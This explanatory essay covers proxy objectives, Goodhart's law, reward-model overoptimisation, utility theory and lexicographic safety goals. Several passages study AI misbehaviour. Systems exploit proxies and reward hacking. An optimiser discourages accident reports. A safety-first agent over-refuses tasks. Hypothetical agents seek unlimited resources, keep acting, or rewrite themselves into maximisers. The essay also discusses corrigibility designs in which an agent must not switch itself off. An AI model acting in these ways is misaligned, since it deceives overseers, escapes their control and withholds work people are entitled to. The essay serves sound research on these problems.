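# Real-valued objectives, measurement granularity and the divergence of proxies from goals under strong optimisation

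## Goals, proxies, scales and optimisation pressure

A real-valued objective is a rule that assigns one real number to every possible outcome. An optimiser is any process that looks for outcomes with a high number, such as an algorithm that trains a neural network, a firm that pays bonuses on sales, or natural selection. The number usually stands in for something people want that is harder to measure. If the optimiser searches hard enough, the number can keep rising while the thing people want stops improving or gets worse. Economists noticed this pattern in the 1970s and called it Goodhart's law. AI developers encounter it when they train a system to score well on a model of human approval.

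The cause of the damage is less clear. It may be the use of a continuous number, which ranks any two outcomes, however close, and so can always leave something more to gain. Or it may be mismeasurement, in which case a scale with three levels would do no better than one with a million. The difference matters in practice because a coarser or capped score would address the first problem, but only a better measure would address the second.

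### Goals and proxies

A school's goal, or true objective, is for its pupils to learn. Nobody can measure learning directly, so the school sets a test and the score becomes the proxy, the measurable quantity that someone optimises in place of the goal. A head teacher who chooses teaching methods by the scores they produce is the optimiser.

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, put this in symbols. A system can be in various states s. The goal gives each state a number G(s), and the proxy gives it another number, M(s). Whoever is in charge cannot see G, and so picks a threshold c and allows only states in which M(s) is at least c. Raising c selects harder. (That the goal can itself be one number per state is an assumption, and a contestable one.)

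People usually choose a proxy because it correlates with the goal. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that a positive correlation between proxy and target, observed under ordinary conditions, does not establish that the policy with the highest expected proxy also has the highest expected target. Suppose that weak lessons produce 40 units of learning and an average score of 45, good lessons produce 60 and 65, and drilling on old exam papers produces 50 and 80. Learning and scores correlate at about 0.57 across the three methods, but a head teacher who maximises the score picks drilling, and the pupils learn less than they would have from good lessons. If drilling is not an option, a head teacher who maximises the score picks good lessons, which also produce the most learning. Whether a proxy does harm therefore depends on which options the optimiser can reach as well as on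 the proxy, and *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* warns against concluding that every proxy turns harmful or that more optimisation always hurts.

### Rewards, policies and reward models

In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions, and the training algorithm makes those with a high score, called the reward, more likely. A policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. For a chatbot, the situation is the user's prompt and the action is the response.

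In a video game, the designer can take the reward directly from the screen. Measuring something like the helpfulness of a response is slow and expensive because people have to check each answer carefully. In the usual workaround, which OpenAI describes, annotators judge a limited number of responses, and engineers train a second model, called the reward model, to predict those judgements. The predictions then serve as the proxy. Even accurate predictions can miss what the developers care about, because the annotators sometimes prefer an answer that only looks right.

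Maier, Maier and David (2025) point out in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that training also does not produce a system that fully satisfies the proxy, the objective its designers wrote down. The network may be too small to represent the best solution, the data are finite, and the search stops early. A vision model told to recognise insects can fail on an insect against a new background if it has only seen insects on leaves, even though the instruction was sound. A bad outcome alone is therefore poor evidence that the proxy was at fault.

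### What a number adds to a ranking

An ordinal scale records only order. Finishing places in a race are ordinal because they record who finished ahead of whom, but not by how much. On an interval scale, equal differences represent equal amounts, although the zero and the unit are arbitrary. Temperature in Celsius is the standard example. The difference between 10 and 20 degrees equals that between 20 and 30, but 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10.

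A ranking is enough to pick the single best item from a list. Maier and colleagues note that any monotone transform of an objective (a rescaling that keeps the order, or exactly reverses it if one then minimises instead of maximising) leaves the best solution unchanged. A ranking is not enough for comparing averages, which also depend on the sizes of the gaps between scores. Designers almost always compare averages, because a policy produces a spread of outcomes and they judge it by its expected reward. If one teaching method brings every pupil to 60, and another brings half to 78 and leaves half at 40, the first has the higher average, 60 against 59. Squaring every score keeps the pupils in the same order, but the averages become 3,600 and 3,842, so the second method now ranks higher.

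Reward models get their gaps from a formula known as the Bradley–Terry model. It assumes that an annotator who compares responses i and j prefers i with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−(Rᵢ − Rⱼ)/β)),

where Rᵢ and Rⱼ are the two rewards and β sets how noisy the annotators are. With β equal to 1, a lead of one point means that the annotator picks the better response about 73% of the time, and a lead of two points about 88%. Only the difference appears in the formula, so adding ten to every score changes nothing. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, for this reason shifted each of their reward models so that the starting policy scored zero on average. In this respect the scores behave like temperatures. What a gap measures, strictly, is how reliably people prefer one response to another, and that need not match how much better it is. A small improvement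 that every annotator spots produces a wide gap, while a large one that most of them overlook produces a narrow gap.

Granularity is the number of distinct levels a measure can report. A pass mark of 50 puts scores of 51 and 95 on the same level and scores of 49 and 51 on different ones. Percentage marks restore the distinction between 51 and 95, which is surely real, but they also introduce a distinction between 71 and 72, which may reflect only how well a pupil slept. An optimiser that maximises the mark treats both differences as gains. Coarsening the scale removes real distinctions along with spurious ones, and it creates an incentive to push scores just over the boundary, as threshold targets in public services show.

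### Measuring optimisation pressure

Optimisation pressure is how strongly a process selects options for a high proxy score. The simplest measure of it is the fraction of options kept. A head teacher who keeps only the top thousandth of teaching methods applies much more pressure than one who keeps the top quarter.

For policies, which shift probabilities about and need not cut anything off, researchers mostly use KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler divergence). For each response, one takes the probability under the new policy π, divides it by the probability under the starting policy π₀, and takes the logarithm. The KL divergence is the average of this quantity over the responses that the new policy produces:

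KL(π ‖ π₀) = E[ln(π(y)/π₀(y))], with y drawn from π.

The KL divergence is zero if the policy has not changed. It is measured in nats with natural logarithms and in bits with base-2 logarithms, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. The two measures agree where both apply. If the new policy returns only responses from the top fraction f, each of those responses becomes 1/f times as likely as before, so the KL divergence is ln(1/f). Keeping the top quarter gives a divergence of 1.39 nats, or two bits.

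Best-of-n sampling is the simplest optimiser in this literature: draw n responses from the starting policy and keep the one with the highest proxy score. Its KL divergence has a neat form,

KL = ln n − (n−1)/n,

and the derivation is short. Give each response a percentile u between 0 and 1, its place in the ranking by proxy score. A single draw is equally likely to land anywhere. The highest of n draws lands below u only if all n do, which has probability uⁿ, so its density at u is n·uⁿ⁻¹. The KL divergence is the average of the logarithm of that density, ln n + (n−1)·ln u. Under the same density ln u averages −1/n, and the formula follows. Only the ranking enters the calculation.

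| Candidates, n | KL of best-of-n (nats) | KL of best-of-n (bits) | KL of keeping only the top 1/n (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.92 | 1.39 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 4.58 | 4.16 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 14.43 | 11.00 |

For large n, the formula gives about one nat less than a strict cut at the top 1/n, because the best of n draws lands in that top slice only about 63% of the time. The values of n in the table all come from practice. In WebGPT, a system that answered questions by browsing the web, OpenAI found that choosing among just four candidates significantly improved results with human judges, and that the best of 64 outperformed a model trained by reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues went up to 60,000 to test a prediction they had made from smaller samples. Going from 64 to 60,000 takes more than 900 times as much work but only about triples the KL divergence, so developers who want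 more pressure turn to reinforcement learning.

Many papers used the formula without stating the condition under which it is accurate. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula is an upper bound on the true KL divergence, and is close to it when the n draws are unlikely to contain the same response twice. Long free-form answers usually meet that condition. In their counterexample, a model has two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. As n grows, best-of-n returns the better output almost every time, and the true KL divergence never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit.

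A more serious weakness is that KL divergence measures how far a policy has moved in any direction, not just towards a high score. Gao and colleagues observe that some changes to a policy raise the divergence without affecting the proxy or the goal, and that a small, well-chosen change could alter behaviour a great deal while adding little divergence. In their experiments, reinforcement learning increased KL divergence far more than best-of-n did for a similar effect. They conclude that the measure gives clean trends within one method but should not be used to compare methods.

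Even so, KL divergence remains the usual way to control optimisation pressure. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, define the trained policy as the one with the highest proxy reward within a fixed KL budget K, and say that K constrains optimisation pressure. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) likewise treats pressure as a parameter that a designer can lower by tightening the constraints on the system.

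### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law began as a joke in a footnote. Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, had helped to estimate how much money people in Britain would want to hold at given incomes and interest rates. The relation looked stable, and the Bank used it as one argument for lifting direct controls on lending in 1971 and relying on interest rates instead. Banks then competed for deposits by offering higher interest rates, and the broad money supply grew much faster than the relation implied. The relation broke down within a couple of years of being estimated. Other developed countries had similar trouble in those years. Goodhart noticed that the measure of money that failed worst was almost always the one the central bank had chosen as its guide.

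The paper with the footnote was for a conference in Sydney in July 1975, and the Reserve Bank of Australia records it as the first reference to Goodhart's law. Manheim and Garrabrant quote the law as "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon ..."

The best-known version of Goodhart's law is a later one by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern. In *'Improving ratings'* (1997), an article on audit in British universities, she wrote, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Strathern credited the idea to Keith Hoskin, who had published a close variant the year before. Her example was the upper second-class degree. The more everyone expects students to get one, the less it distinguishes between them. Degree class is a coarse measure with only a handful of levels, so the best-known statement of the law was not specifically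 about continuous scales.

Both wordings describe a symptom, and several mechanisms can produce it. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four:

- Regressional: choosing the highest scores also means choosing lucky errors, so the goal falls short of what the scores suggest.
- Extremal: very high scores occur under conditions unlike those in which anyone checked the link between score and goal.
- Causal: the person in charge intervenes in a way that breaks the link, for instance by raising the score directly.
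- Adversarial: someone else, with different aims, exploits the choice of measure.

The variants often occur together, and the boundaries depend on who is acting. A teacher who alters some of the test scores she relies on to judge learning produces the causal variant, but the same act is adversarial if the authorities use those scores to judge her. Gao and colleagues similarly describe two ways to classify answer length in reward models. The variant is extremal if longer answers are better throughout the training data but stop being better beyond some length. It is causal if informative answers merely tend to be longer, so that selecting for length yields longer answers that are no more informative. They did not expect the adversarial variant in their experiments, because the models of 2022 were too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately.

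Manheim and Garrabrant describe a Goodhart effect as a collapse in the statistical relation between goal and proxy. Performance on the goal may still improve, but by less than the proxy score suggests. Aouad and colleagues define overoptimisation as the regime in which more proxy reward means strictly less true reward, and they call it an extreme form of Goodhart's law.

### The scale and the error

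A measure's accuracy is independent of its granularity. A refiner who wants as much gold as possible can weigh the output to the milligram and keep increasing that weight indefinitely without diverging from the goal, because the weight of the gold is the goal. A school that passes or fails its pupils on attendance uses the coarsest possible scale, and may misjudge what half of them have learned.

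The four mechanisms give some reason to suspect the proxy's error before its scale. In the model that Manheim and Garrabrant use for the regressional and extremal variants, the proxy is a real number, but the person in charge uses it only to make a pass/fail decision about which states are allowed, and the proxy still diverges from the goal. Altering marks is also no harder on a pass/fail register than on a list of percentages.

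The scale can still matter because it affects how much optimisation pressure is possible. The two-output example of Beirami and colleagues also applies to a pass/fail score that half of all responses pass, if ties are broken at random. Once nearly every batch of candidates contains a pass, drawing more candidates adds almost no further selection, and the KL divergence levels off at 0.69 nats. A continuous score over a large enough set of responses has no such limit. But the limit depends on the pass mark as well as the number of levels. For a pass rate p, it is ln(1/p) nats. A test that one response in a thousand passes therefore allows up to 6.9 nats, more than twice the KL divergence from choosing the best of 64 responses on a continuous score.

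## What a single real number can and cannot express

A designer who writes a goal as one number per outcome has already assumed something about the goal. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who founded game theory, worked out in the 1940s what that assumption is. They considered lotteries, meaning lists of possible outcomes with a probability for each. Choosing a policy amounts to choosing a lottery, since nobody knows exactly what the policy will bring about. Their theorem rests on four axioms about a person's preferences over lotteries:

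- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the person prefers one or finds them equally good.
- Transitivity: a person who finds A at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, finds A at least as good as C.
- Independence: a person who prefers A to B also prefers a coin toss between A and C to the same coin toss between B and C, whatever C is and however the coin is weighted.
- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

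If all four axioms hold, and only then, we can give every outcome a number, called its utility, so that the person always prefers the lottery with the higher average utility. These utilities form an interval scale, like temperature in Celsius. *From Axioms to Algorithms* (2025) contains a computer-checked proof of the theorem. The remaining disagreement is about the axioms.

### Where the number comes from

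The continuity axiom allows a ranking to be turned into numbers. Suppose a customer would rather receive a parcel today than tomorrow, and tomorrow rather than never. If "today" has a utility of 1 and "never" has a utility of 0, we can find the utility of "tomorrow" by comparing certain delivery tomorrow with a gamble between today and never. Continuity guarantees that some probability of delivery today makes the two options equally good, and without that break-even point we could not assign "tomorrow" a number. If the probability is 90%, the utility of "tomorrow" is 0.9.

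The continuity axiom is harder to accept when the worst outcome is terrible. Most people prefer £20 to £10, and £10 to being killed. The axiom then implies that they would accept some chance of death, perhaps one in ten billion, to get £20 instead of £10. Many people say they would accept no such risk. Defenders of the axiom reply that the same people will cross a busy road to save a few pounds.

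The other axioms have critics too. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) points out that having no preference between two things is different from finding them equally good, and mentions justice and mercy as values that some philosophers consider impossible to compare. *What If Utility Functions Do Not Exist?* (Roberts, 1970) repeats an example about transitivity from the psychologist Duncan Luce. Someone prefers coffee with one spoon of sugar to coffee with four, but cannot taste a difference of a hundredth of a gram. In a series of cups that goes from one spoon to four in steps that small, each cup is as good to the drinker as the next. By transitivity the first would then be as good as the last, which it is not. A utility function avoids the contradiction only by ranking cups that the drinker cannot tell apart. One remedy Roberts describes is to keep the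 numbers but count one cup as better than another only if its number is higher by some fixed margin.

*From Axioms to Algorithms* also proposes a way to certify that a reward model satisfies the axioms, although compliance is an assumption in its code. Such a certificate would be of little use anyway, because any system that ranks lotteries by their average score satisfies all four axioms, whether or not the annotators who trained it do.

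### A ranking that no function reproduces

In 1954 the economist Gérard Debreu gave an example of a consistent ranking that no real-valued function can represent. The ranking, called a lexicographic preference, orders all the points (x, y) in the plane the way a dictionary orders words. A point with a larger x is always better, and y matters only if the x values are equal.

1. For each x, the point (x, 1) is better than (x, 0), so u(x, 1) is greater than u(x, 0), and there is an interval of numbers between them.
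2. If x′ is greater than x, then (x′, 0) is better than (x, 1), so the whole interval for x′ lies above the whole interval for x. No two intervals overlap.
3. Every interval contains a fraction. Picking one from each interval gives every x a fraction of its own.
4. One can arrange all the fractions in a single endless list, but Georg Cantor proved that no such list can hold all the real numbers. There are too few fractions to go round, so u cannot exist.

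The proof uses no averages or probabilities, and it rules out jagged functions as well as smooth ones. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) note in *Beyond Scalar Rewards* that a square and a line contain equally many points, but no mapping from the square to the line preserves the order.

The problem disappears with finitely many options, because one can number them from worst to best. Roberts treats ranking and numbering as equivalent when the set of alternatives is finite, "as it is in all practical examples". If a safety score and a speed score both run from 0 to 999 in whole points, then 1,000 × safety + speed reproduces the lexicographic ranking exactly. Only the first score needs to be coarse. If safety is pass/fail and speed can take any value from 0 up to, but not including, 200 km/h, adding 200 to the speed for a pass also reproduces the ranking. Making the first score coarser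 helps because Debreu's argument relies on a separate interval for every value of that score.

The problem returns when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose a delivery has only three possible outcomes, fast, slow or an accident, and safety always comes before speed. The probability of an accident can be any number between 0 and 1. At each probability below 1, it is better for the delivery to be fast than slow if there is no accident, so each probability needs its own interval of real numbers, and Debreu's argument applies again.

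### The price in a finite penalty

Engineers who want "safety first" usually settle for a large penalty. Suppose an accident costs 1,000,000 units and a shortcut gains 10. The shortcut raises the expected score whenever the added risk p satisfies

10 − 1,000,000 × p > 0,

that is, whenever p is below 1 in 100,000. A system that maximises this score will accept any such risk for 10 units, and for anything over 1,000,000 units it will accept a certain accident. Raising the penalty to a billion moves the first threshold to 1 in 100 million. In general a penalty M lets a gain g buy a risk of up to g/M, so every finite penalty sets a price.

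Small risks also add up. If a fleet takes the shortcut a million times at a risk of 1 in 200,000, it will have five accidents on average. Its score still rises by 5 million units, because the shortcuts add 10 million and the accidents subtract 5 million.

An infinite penalty does not solve the problem, because any option with some chance of an accident then has an expected score of minus infinity, and a risk of one in a billion ties with a risk of one in two. *The Archimedean trap* (Alexander, 2020) cites the same difficulty from research on cancer treatment, where the designers wanted to avoid a patient's death above all else but had to choose an arbitrary finite penalty.

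A finite penalty on risk can give safety strict priority if the possible gain is bounded and unequal risks differ by at least some fixed amount. For example, if no option gains more than 10 units over another and unequal risks differ by at least one in a million, any penalty above 10 million puts the safer option first. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) uses a similar construction for agents that should let people correct them or switch them off. It adds up five bounded utilities with decreasing weights, the ordinary task last. The first takes only three values: +1 if the agent waits for the human's decision, −1 if it acts alone or switches itself off, and 0 otherwise.

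How large the penalty must be depends on the environment, and even in a known environment there may be no penalty that ranks every policy correctly. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) proves that no single reward function is equivalent to a lexicographic objective over two rewards, except in special cases, such as when one reward is trivial or the two always agree. A large enough weight correctly ranks all policies that take one fixed action in each state, because a finite environment has only finitely many of them. But it misranks some policies that choose partly at random, as chatbots do when they sample a response. Those errors could matter in practice because training usually stops before it reaches the best policy and has to compare imperfect ones.

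### Rewards that add up over time

The theorem assigns a utility to a whole course of events, but a reinforcement learning system receives its reward step by step. Richard Sutton, one of the founders of the field, proposed the reward hypothesis, which holds that everything people mean by goals amounts to maximising the expected total of one numerical signal. Bowling and colleagues investigated when it is true. The four axioms alone allow reward to be defined as the change in utility that each new event brings. But that reward may depend on everything that has happened so far, which the system may be unable to remember.

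A reward that depends only on the latest event requires a fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference. Take two possible futures, A and B, and put the same event t in front of both. The axiom requires that this multiply the difference in value between them by a factor γ(t), between 0 and 1, which is the same for every pair of futures:

u(t, then A) − u(t, then B) = γ(t) × (u(A) − u(B)).

Rearranging shows that u(t, then A) − γ(t)·u(A) is the same for every future A. Call this constant r(t), and it follows that

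u(t, then A) = r(t) + γ(t)·u(A).

The value of a history is thus the reward for its first event plus the discounted value of the rest. Bowling and colleagues prove that, under their interpretation of the hypothesis, the five axioms are necessary and sufficient for value to take this form. They say the result neither affirms nor refutes the hypothesis.

Ordinary goals can break the fifth axiom. For example, a diner may want fish one night and meat the next, in either order, but never the same dish twice in a row. A reward that depends only on the latest dish cannot express this preference. The designer can fix this by letting the reward depend on the previous dish too, and Bowling and colleagues mention similar repairs for other violations. The goal still fits on a single scale once the reward includes this information. Extra memory does not help with lexicographic goals, which violate continuity.

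### Utilities with two coordinates

In the 1950s, the mathematician Melvin Hausner studied what happens if one drops continuity but keeps completeness, transitivity and independence. One still averages utilities, but each utility becomes a list of numbers, and one compares two lists lexicographically, by the first entry where they differ. Anyone who accepts those three axioms can therefore represent utility only as a single number or as a list compared this way.

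Hausner's theorem does not specify how long the list must be. Shakerinava and colleagues identify a simple case in which its length is two. They assume one outcome so bad that any chance of it, however small, makes a lottery worse than every safe lottery. This axiom, which they call Safety First, contradicts continuity. Let p and q be safe lotteries with p better than q. A gamble between p and the disaster is worse than q at every positive chance of disaster and better than q at zero chance, so it is never exactly as good as q, as continuity requires it to be at some chance. If continuity still holds among the safe outcomes, and at least two of them differ in value, every safe outcome has a utility of the form (0, v) and the disaster has (−1, 0).

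The first coordinate of a lottery's utility is then minus the probability of disaster. If one route has a 0.1% risk of disaster and is otherwise worth 50 units, and another has a 0.2% risk and is otherwise worth 2,000, their utilities are (−0.001, 49.95) and (−0.002, 1,996). The first route ranks higher because its first coordinate is larger. If disaster is instead given a penalty of 1,000,000 units in a single score, the routes score about −950 and −4, and the second ranks higher.

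Capping the risk is a third method, and it behaves differently from both lexicographic optimisation and a penalty. Shakerinava and colleagues illustrate this with a target on the far side of an unsafe region. Lexicographic optimisation or a cap of zero leads to a path around the region, while a penalty or a cap above zero leads to a shorter path that crosses a corner of it.

A cap on average risk also breaks the independence axiom, as Bowling and colleagues show. Suppose the average safety margin must not fall below zero. Plan A has an output of 5 and a margin of 0, plan B an output of 10 and a margin of −1, and plan C an output of 0 and a margin of 1. The rule allows A and forbids B. But if a fair coin toss decides between A and C, or between B and C, both mixtures satisfy the rule, and the one containing B has the higher average output, 5 against 2.5, so the preference reverses. As a result,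 the best policy under a cap may have to act at random, and may depend on where the system starts. Shakerinava and colleagues prove that lexicographic goals avoid both complications if later rewards count for less than earlier ones.

### What strict priority costs

A strictly lexicographic agent that ranks safety first will give up any amount of output for any reduction in risk. A delivery van is less likely to have an accident in the depot than on the road, so such an agent would never send it out. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues for giving shutdown instructions and moral rules this kind of priority. In a similar example from the paper, a robot may refuse to take the car and fetch a coffee because doing so would violate the higher rule "don't kill". The paper accepts that such rules are much harder to apply when outcomes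 are uncertain, but considers the problem solvable if the system has a safe state to fall back to.

The lower goals also hardly ever affect the choice, because they matter only when two options tie on the first coordinate, and two estimated risks are almost never exactly equal. Ties occur in Shakerinava and colleagues' worked example only because every hazardous square on their map carries a risk of exactly 0.1. They concede that goals which rule out all trade-offs may be uncommon in practice.

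Counting breaches in whole units makes ties more likely. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) does this with an agent that first minimises the expected number of norm violations and considers its reward last. Other designs loosen the priority between objectives. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) trains a policy on the first objective, then more slowly on the second, provided the result for the first gets no worse. *Bounded Robustness in Reinforcement Learning via Lexicographic Objectives* (2022) requires only that the policy do reasonably well on each objective before moving to the next, because the aim is robustness "but not at any price".

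This kind of tolerance creates its own problems. Suppose an agent treats risks within 0.1 percentage points of each other as equal and otherwise takes the safer route.

| Route | Accident risk | Parcels delivered |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0% | 10 |
| B | 0.08% | 20 |
| C | 0.16% | 30 |

The agent prefers B to A and C to B, because in each pair it treats the risks as equal and the preferred route allows more deliveries. But it prefers A to C, which completes a cycle, so the tolerance makes its preferences intransitive. Measuring the tolerance from the safest available route removes the cycle, but the agent's choice can then depend on a route it doesn't use. With all three routes open, the agent takes B. If roadworks close A, B becomes the safest route and the agent switches to C, which is riskier.

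*Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) discusses a tolerance of the second type, such as allowing a journey to be up to 20% slower than the fastest possible. It also reports that a family of learning algorithms with thresholds on the higher-priority goals performs very poorly in most cases. These algorithms assume that the value of an action depends only on the current state, but with a threshold it also depends on the rewards the agent has already collected.

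Sorting risks into fixed bands, say 0 to 0.1% and 0.1 to 0.2%, avoids both the cycle and the switch, and a single number can represent the resulting ranking of routes. This requires a sharp cutoff, so risks of 0.099% and 0.101% fall in different bands.

### The Archimedean trap

Alexander's argument relies on the Archimedean property of the real numbers: any positive amount, added to itself often enough, exceeds any other amount. Alexander calls a measurement accurate if "significantly better" always corresponds to a difference in score of at least some fixed positive amount r. Suppose there is an endless series of songs, each significantly more beautiful than the one before, and another song significantly more beautiful than all of them. Under an accurate measurement, the scores in the series would rise by at least r each time and eventually exceed the best song's score, which contradicts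 its being the best. No real-valued measure of beauty can therefore be accurate in this sense.

No one knows whether beauty has this structure, so Alexander uses an example from mathematics instead. Starting with the standard axioms of arithmetic, one can repeatedly add the statement that the current axioms are consistent. Each theory is significantly stronger than the last, and a further theory is stronger than all of them. A machine with general intelligence could at least attempt to write down strong theories, but no real-valued reward can score the attempts accurately. Alexander concludes that reinforcement learning with real-valued rewards will probably not lead to general intelligence.

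The mathematics is sound, but the conclusion does not follow. A system can attempt a task without having been trained on an accurate score for every possible result. Chatbots trained with real-valued rewards, for example, write songs and proofs on request. The argument also depends on an endless series. There are only finitely many five-minute recordings at CD quality, so a ranking of them fits on a real scale with a fixed gap between neighbours.

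The fixed gap is also a strong requirement. Alexander notes that scores can still preserve the order if the gaps shrink. The songs could score 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 and so on, with 1 for the best. But small measurement errors would eventually swamp the differences between the later songs. This is a real problem, but it comes from noisy measurement and is far from a proof that the system cannot learn.

In Alexander's most persuasive example, an agent accumulates rewards by pressing buttons. A red button always gives a reward of 1. A blue button gives an infinite reward on the 1st, 2nd, 4th, 8th press and so on, and nothing in between. If the designer replaces infinity with 1,000,000, the blue button is the better choice at first. But after press number 1,048,576, the next blue reward is another 1,048,576 presses away and averages less than 1 per press, so the agent does better by switching to red.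 Like the accident penalty, the finite reward can be outweighed by enough small rewards.

Alexander suggests two ways around this limitation. One is to use number systems that contain infinite quantities, although he hesitates to call the most promising of them practical. The other is to train on preferences between options instead of numerical rewards. The reward models behind chatbots learn from preferences, but they still have the limitation because the Bradley–Terry formula turns the preferences back into real numbers. If annotators preferred each song in an endless series to the one before it at least 73% of the time, the scores would rise by about a point or more with each song (with β equal to 1), so there would be no finite score for a song better than all of them.

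### Misdescribed goals and harmful optimisation

Each of these results compares preferences with a formula and shows that the formula misrepresents some of them. None involves a proxy that differs from the goal because someone measured the wrong thing, and none shows that the outcome gets worse as a system searches harder. The axioms also don't specify whether an agent should stop at a good enough result.

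The trade-off set by a finite penalty may be correct. Governments put a value on preventing a death when they decide how much to spend on safer roads, and a designer who accepts similar trade-offs loses nothing by using a single number. Harm arises when the designer wanted strict priority and the system finds a trade that the designer would have refused. The formula misranks such trades however hard the system searches, but a harder search is more likely to find them.

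A faulty measure remains faulty when a goal has two coordinates instead of one. Suppose a delivery firm measures risk by the number of accidents its drivers report. If the objective subtracts 1,000,000 units per report, a system has a reason to discourage a report only when doing so loses fewer units than that. If the number of reports is instead the first coordinate of a lexicographic goal, the measure has the same error, and the system will give up any amount of output to discourage reporting.

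## Whether limited goals limit optimisation

A designer could ask a system for a fixed amount, or for a result that either passes or fails, rather than for as much as possible. For example, a factory's planning agent might have the goal of making exactly a million paperclips. Once it has made them, it has nothing more to gain under that goal, so one might expect it to stop.

Most of the debate about this proposal concerns an idealised agent that always takes the action with the highest expected utility. A trained language model may behave quite differently. This section ends with the few experiments on such models.

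### The million paperclips

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the best-known objection in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). Suppose the agent's utility is 1 if it has made exactly a million paperclips and 0 if it has not. The goal has two levels, but the agent cannot be certain which one it has reached, because a sensor may be faulty or a count wrong. The agent therefore maximises an average,

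1 × P(success) + 0 × P(failure) = P(success),

and a probability can take any value between 0 and 1. In a passage that John Danaher quotes in a summary for IEET (the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies), Bostrom argues that a sensible agent would never consider failure strictly impossible. It would keep working to make failure even less likely. If the goal is at least a million paperclips, it can make spares. If the goal is exactly a million, spares could spoil the result, so it would recount instead.

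Suppose the agent is 90% sure of success when the machines stop, and each recount removes 99% of the remaining doubt.

| Recounts so far | Probability of success | Gain from one more recount |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 0.099 |
| 1 | 0.999 | 0.00099 |
| 2 | 0.99999 | 0.0000099 |

The third recount gains a ten-thousandth as much as the first, but stopping gains nothing, so the agent recounts. Making the goal coarser has not helped, because the agent compares probabilities of reaching it, which still vary continuously.

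The result changes if effort lowers the agent's utility. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), Bostrom writes that even an agent with the goal of making 32 paperclips could seek unlimited resources "if there were no relevant cost to the agent of doing so". If each recount lowers utility by 0.0005, the first two are worth it and the third is not, so the agent stops at 0.99999. If each recount lowers utility by 0.01, the agent stops after one. Making the penalty a hundred times smaller adds only one recount, so even a tiny penalty ends the search quickly.

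Bostrom and Gallow disagree about whether there would be such a cost. Bostrom expects the cost of acquiring resources to fall steeply as technology improves, until a single self-copying space probe could collect them almost without limit. Gallow, in *Instrumental Convergence?*, replies that a cost is something the agent does not want, so nobody can call its costs low without knowing its desires. In Gallow's example, an agent wants only to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible, and stopping to gather resources or improve itself would delay the delivery.

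That reasoning applies only before the delivery. Afterwards, checking that the milk has arrived delays nothing, so the argument about recounting applies again. A fixed deadline would solve this. If the goal is to deliver the milk within ten minutes, nothing the agent does in the eleventh minute can affect whether it succeeded. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's book, suggests short time horizons and goals that take few resources to fulfil as ways to discourage large investments in infrastructure.

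A penalty also has to cover the harm the designer wants to avoid. If the objective penalises only the use of the factory's electricity, the agent has no reason to avoid running its checks on other people's computers.

The designer could instead tell the agent to stop once it is 95% sure of success. That would end the recounting, but Bostrom replies that the agent might reach 95% by a method people would not find natural. The threshold limits how sure the agent needs to be but leaves the choice of method open.

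### Satisficers

A satisficer, a term from the economist Herbert Simon, is an agent that seeks a good enough result instead of the best one. In *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, Stuart Armstrong considers a satisficer that aims only for its expected utility to reach a target. If utility is the number of paperclips and the target is 9, a 90% chance of ten paperclips is enough.

Armstrong argues that a satisficer that can rewrite its own code has an easy way to meet its target by becoming a maximiser. A maximiser always makes the decision with the highest expected utility and a satisficer sometimes does not, so the maximiser can expect to do at least as well. Rewriting itself may also be simpler than working out a complicated plan.

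This shows that a satisficer would accept becoming a maximiser, but not that it would prefer to. As one commenter pointed out, an agent that already expects to meet its target has no reason to change. Another, BruceyB, replied with a case in which the agent does have a reason. Sally, a satisficer with a target of 9 paperclips, is on a game show that begins with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, she can take 9, or refuse them and get 10. As a satisficer she would take the 9, so before the toss she expects

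½ × 8 + ½ × 9 = 8.5,

which is below her target. As a maximiser she would hold out for 10 and expect 9, so she rewrites herself. She could avoid this by choosing her whole strategy in advance, including a refusal of the 9, but then she would act just as a maximiser would.

Other commenters objected that Armstrong's satisficer caps the average, as if its utility were min(E[paperclips], 9). An agent could instead cap the number of paperclips before averaging, which gives E[min(paperclips, 9)]. A gamble with a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of producing 10¹⁰¹ paperclips has an average of 10, so it satisfies the first agent, although that agent will almost certainly end up with nothing. The second agent values the gamble at 9 × 10⁻¹⁰⁰ and would much rather have nine certain paperclips. It also has no reason to rewrite itself on the game show, because it values 9 and 10 paperclips equally.

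Armstrong answered that the second agent is already a maximiser, but one with a bounded utility function. Bostrom's objection therefore still applies to it, since it can always try to make its nine paperclips more certain.

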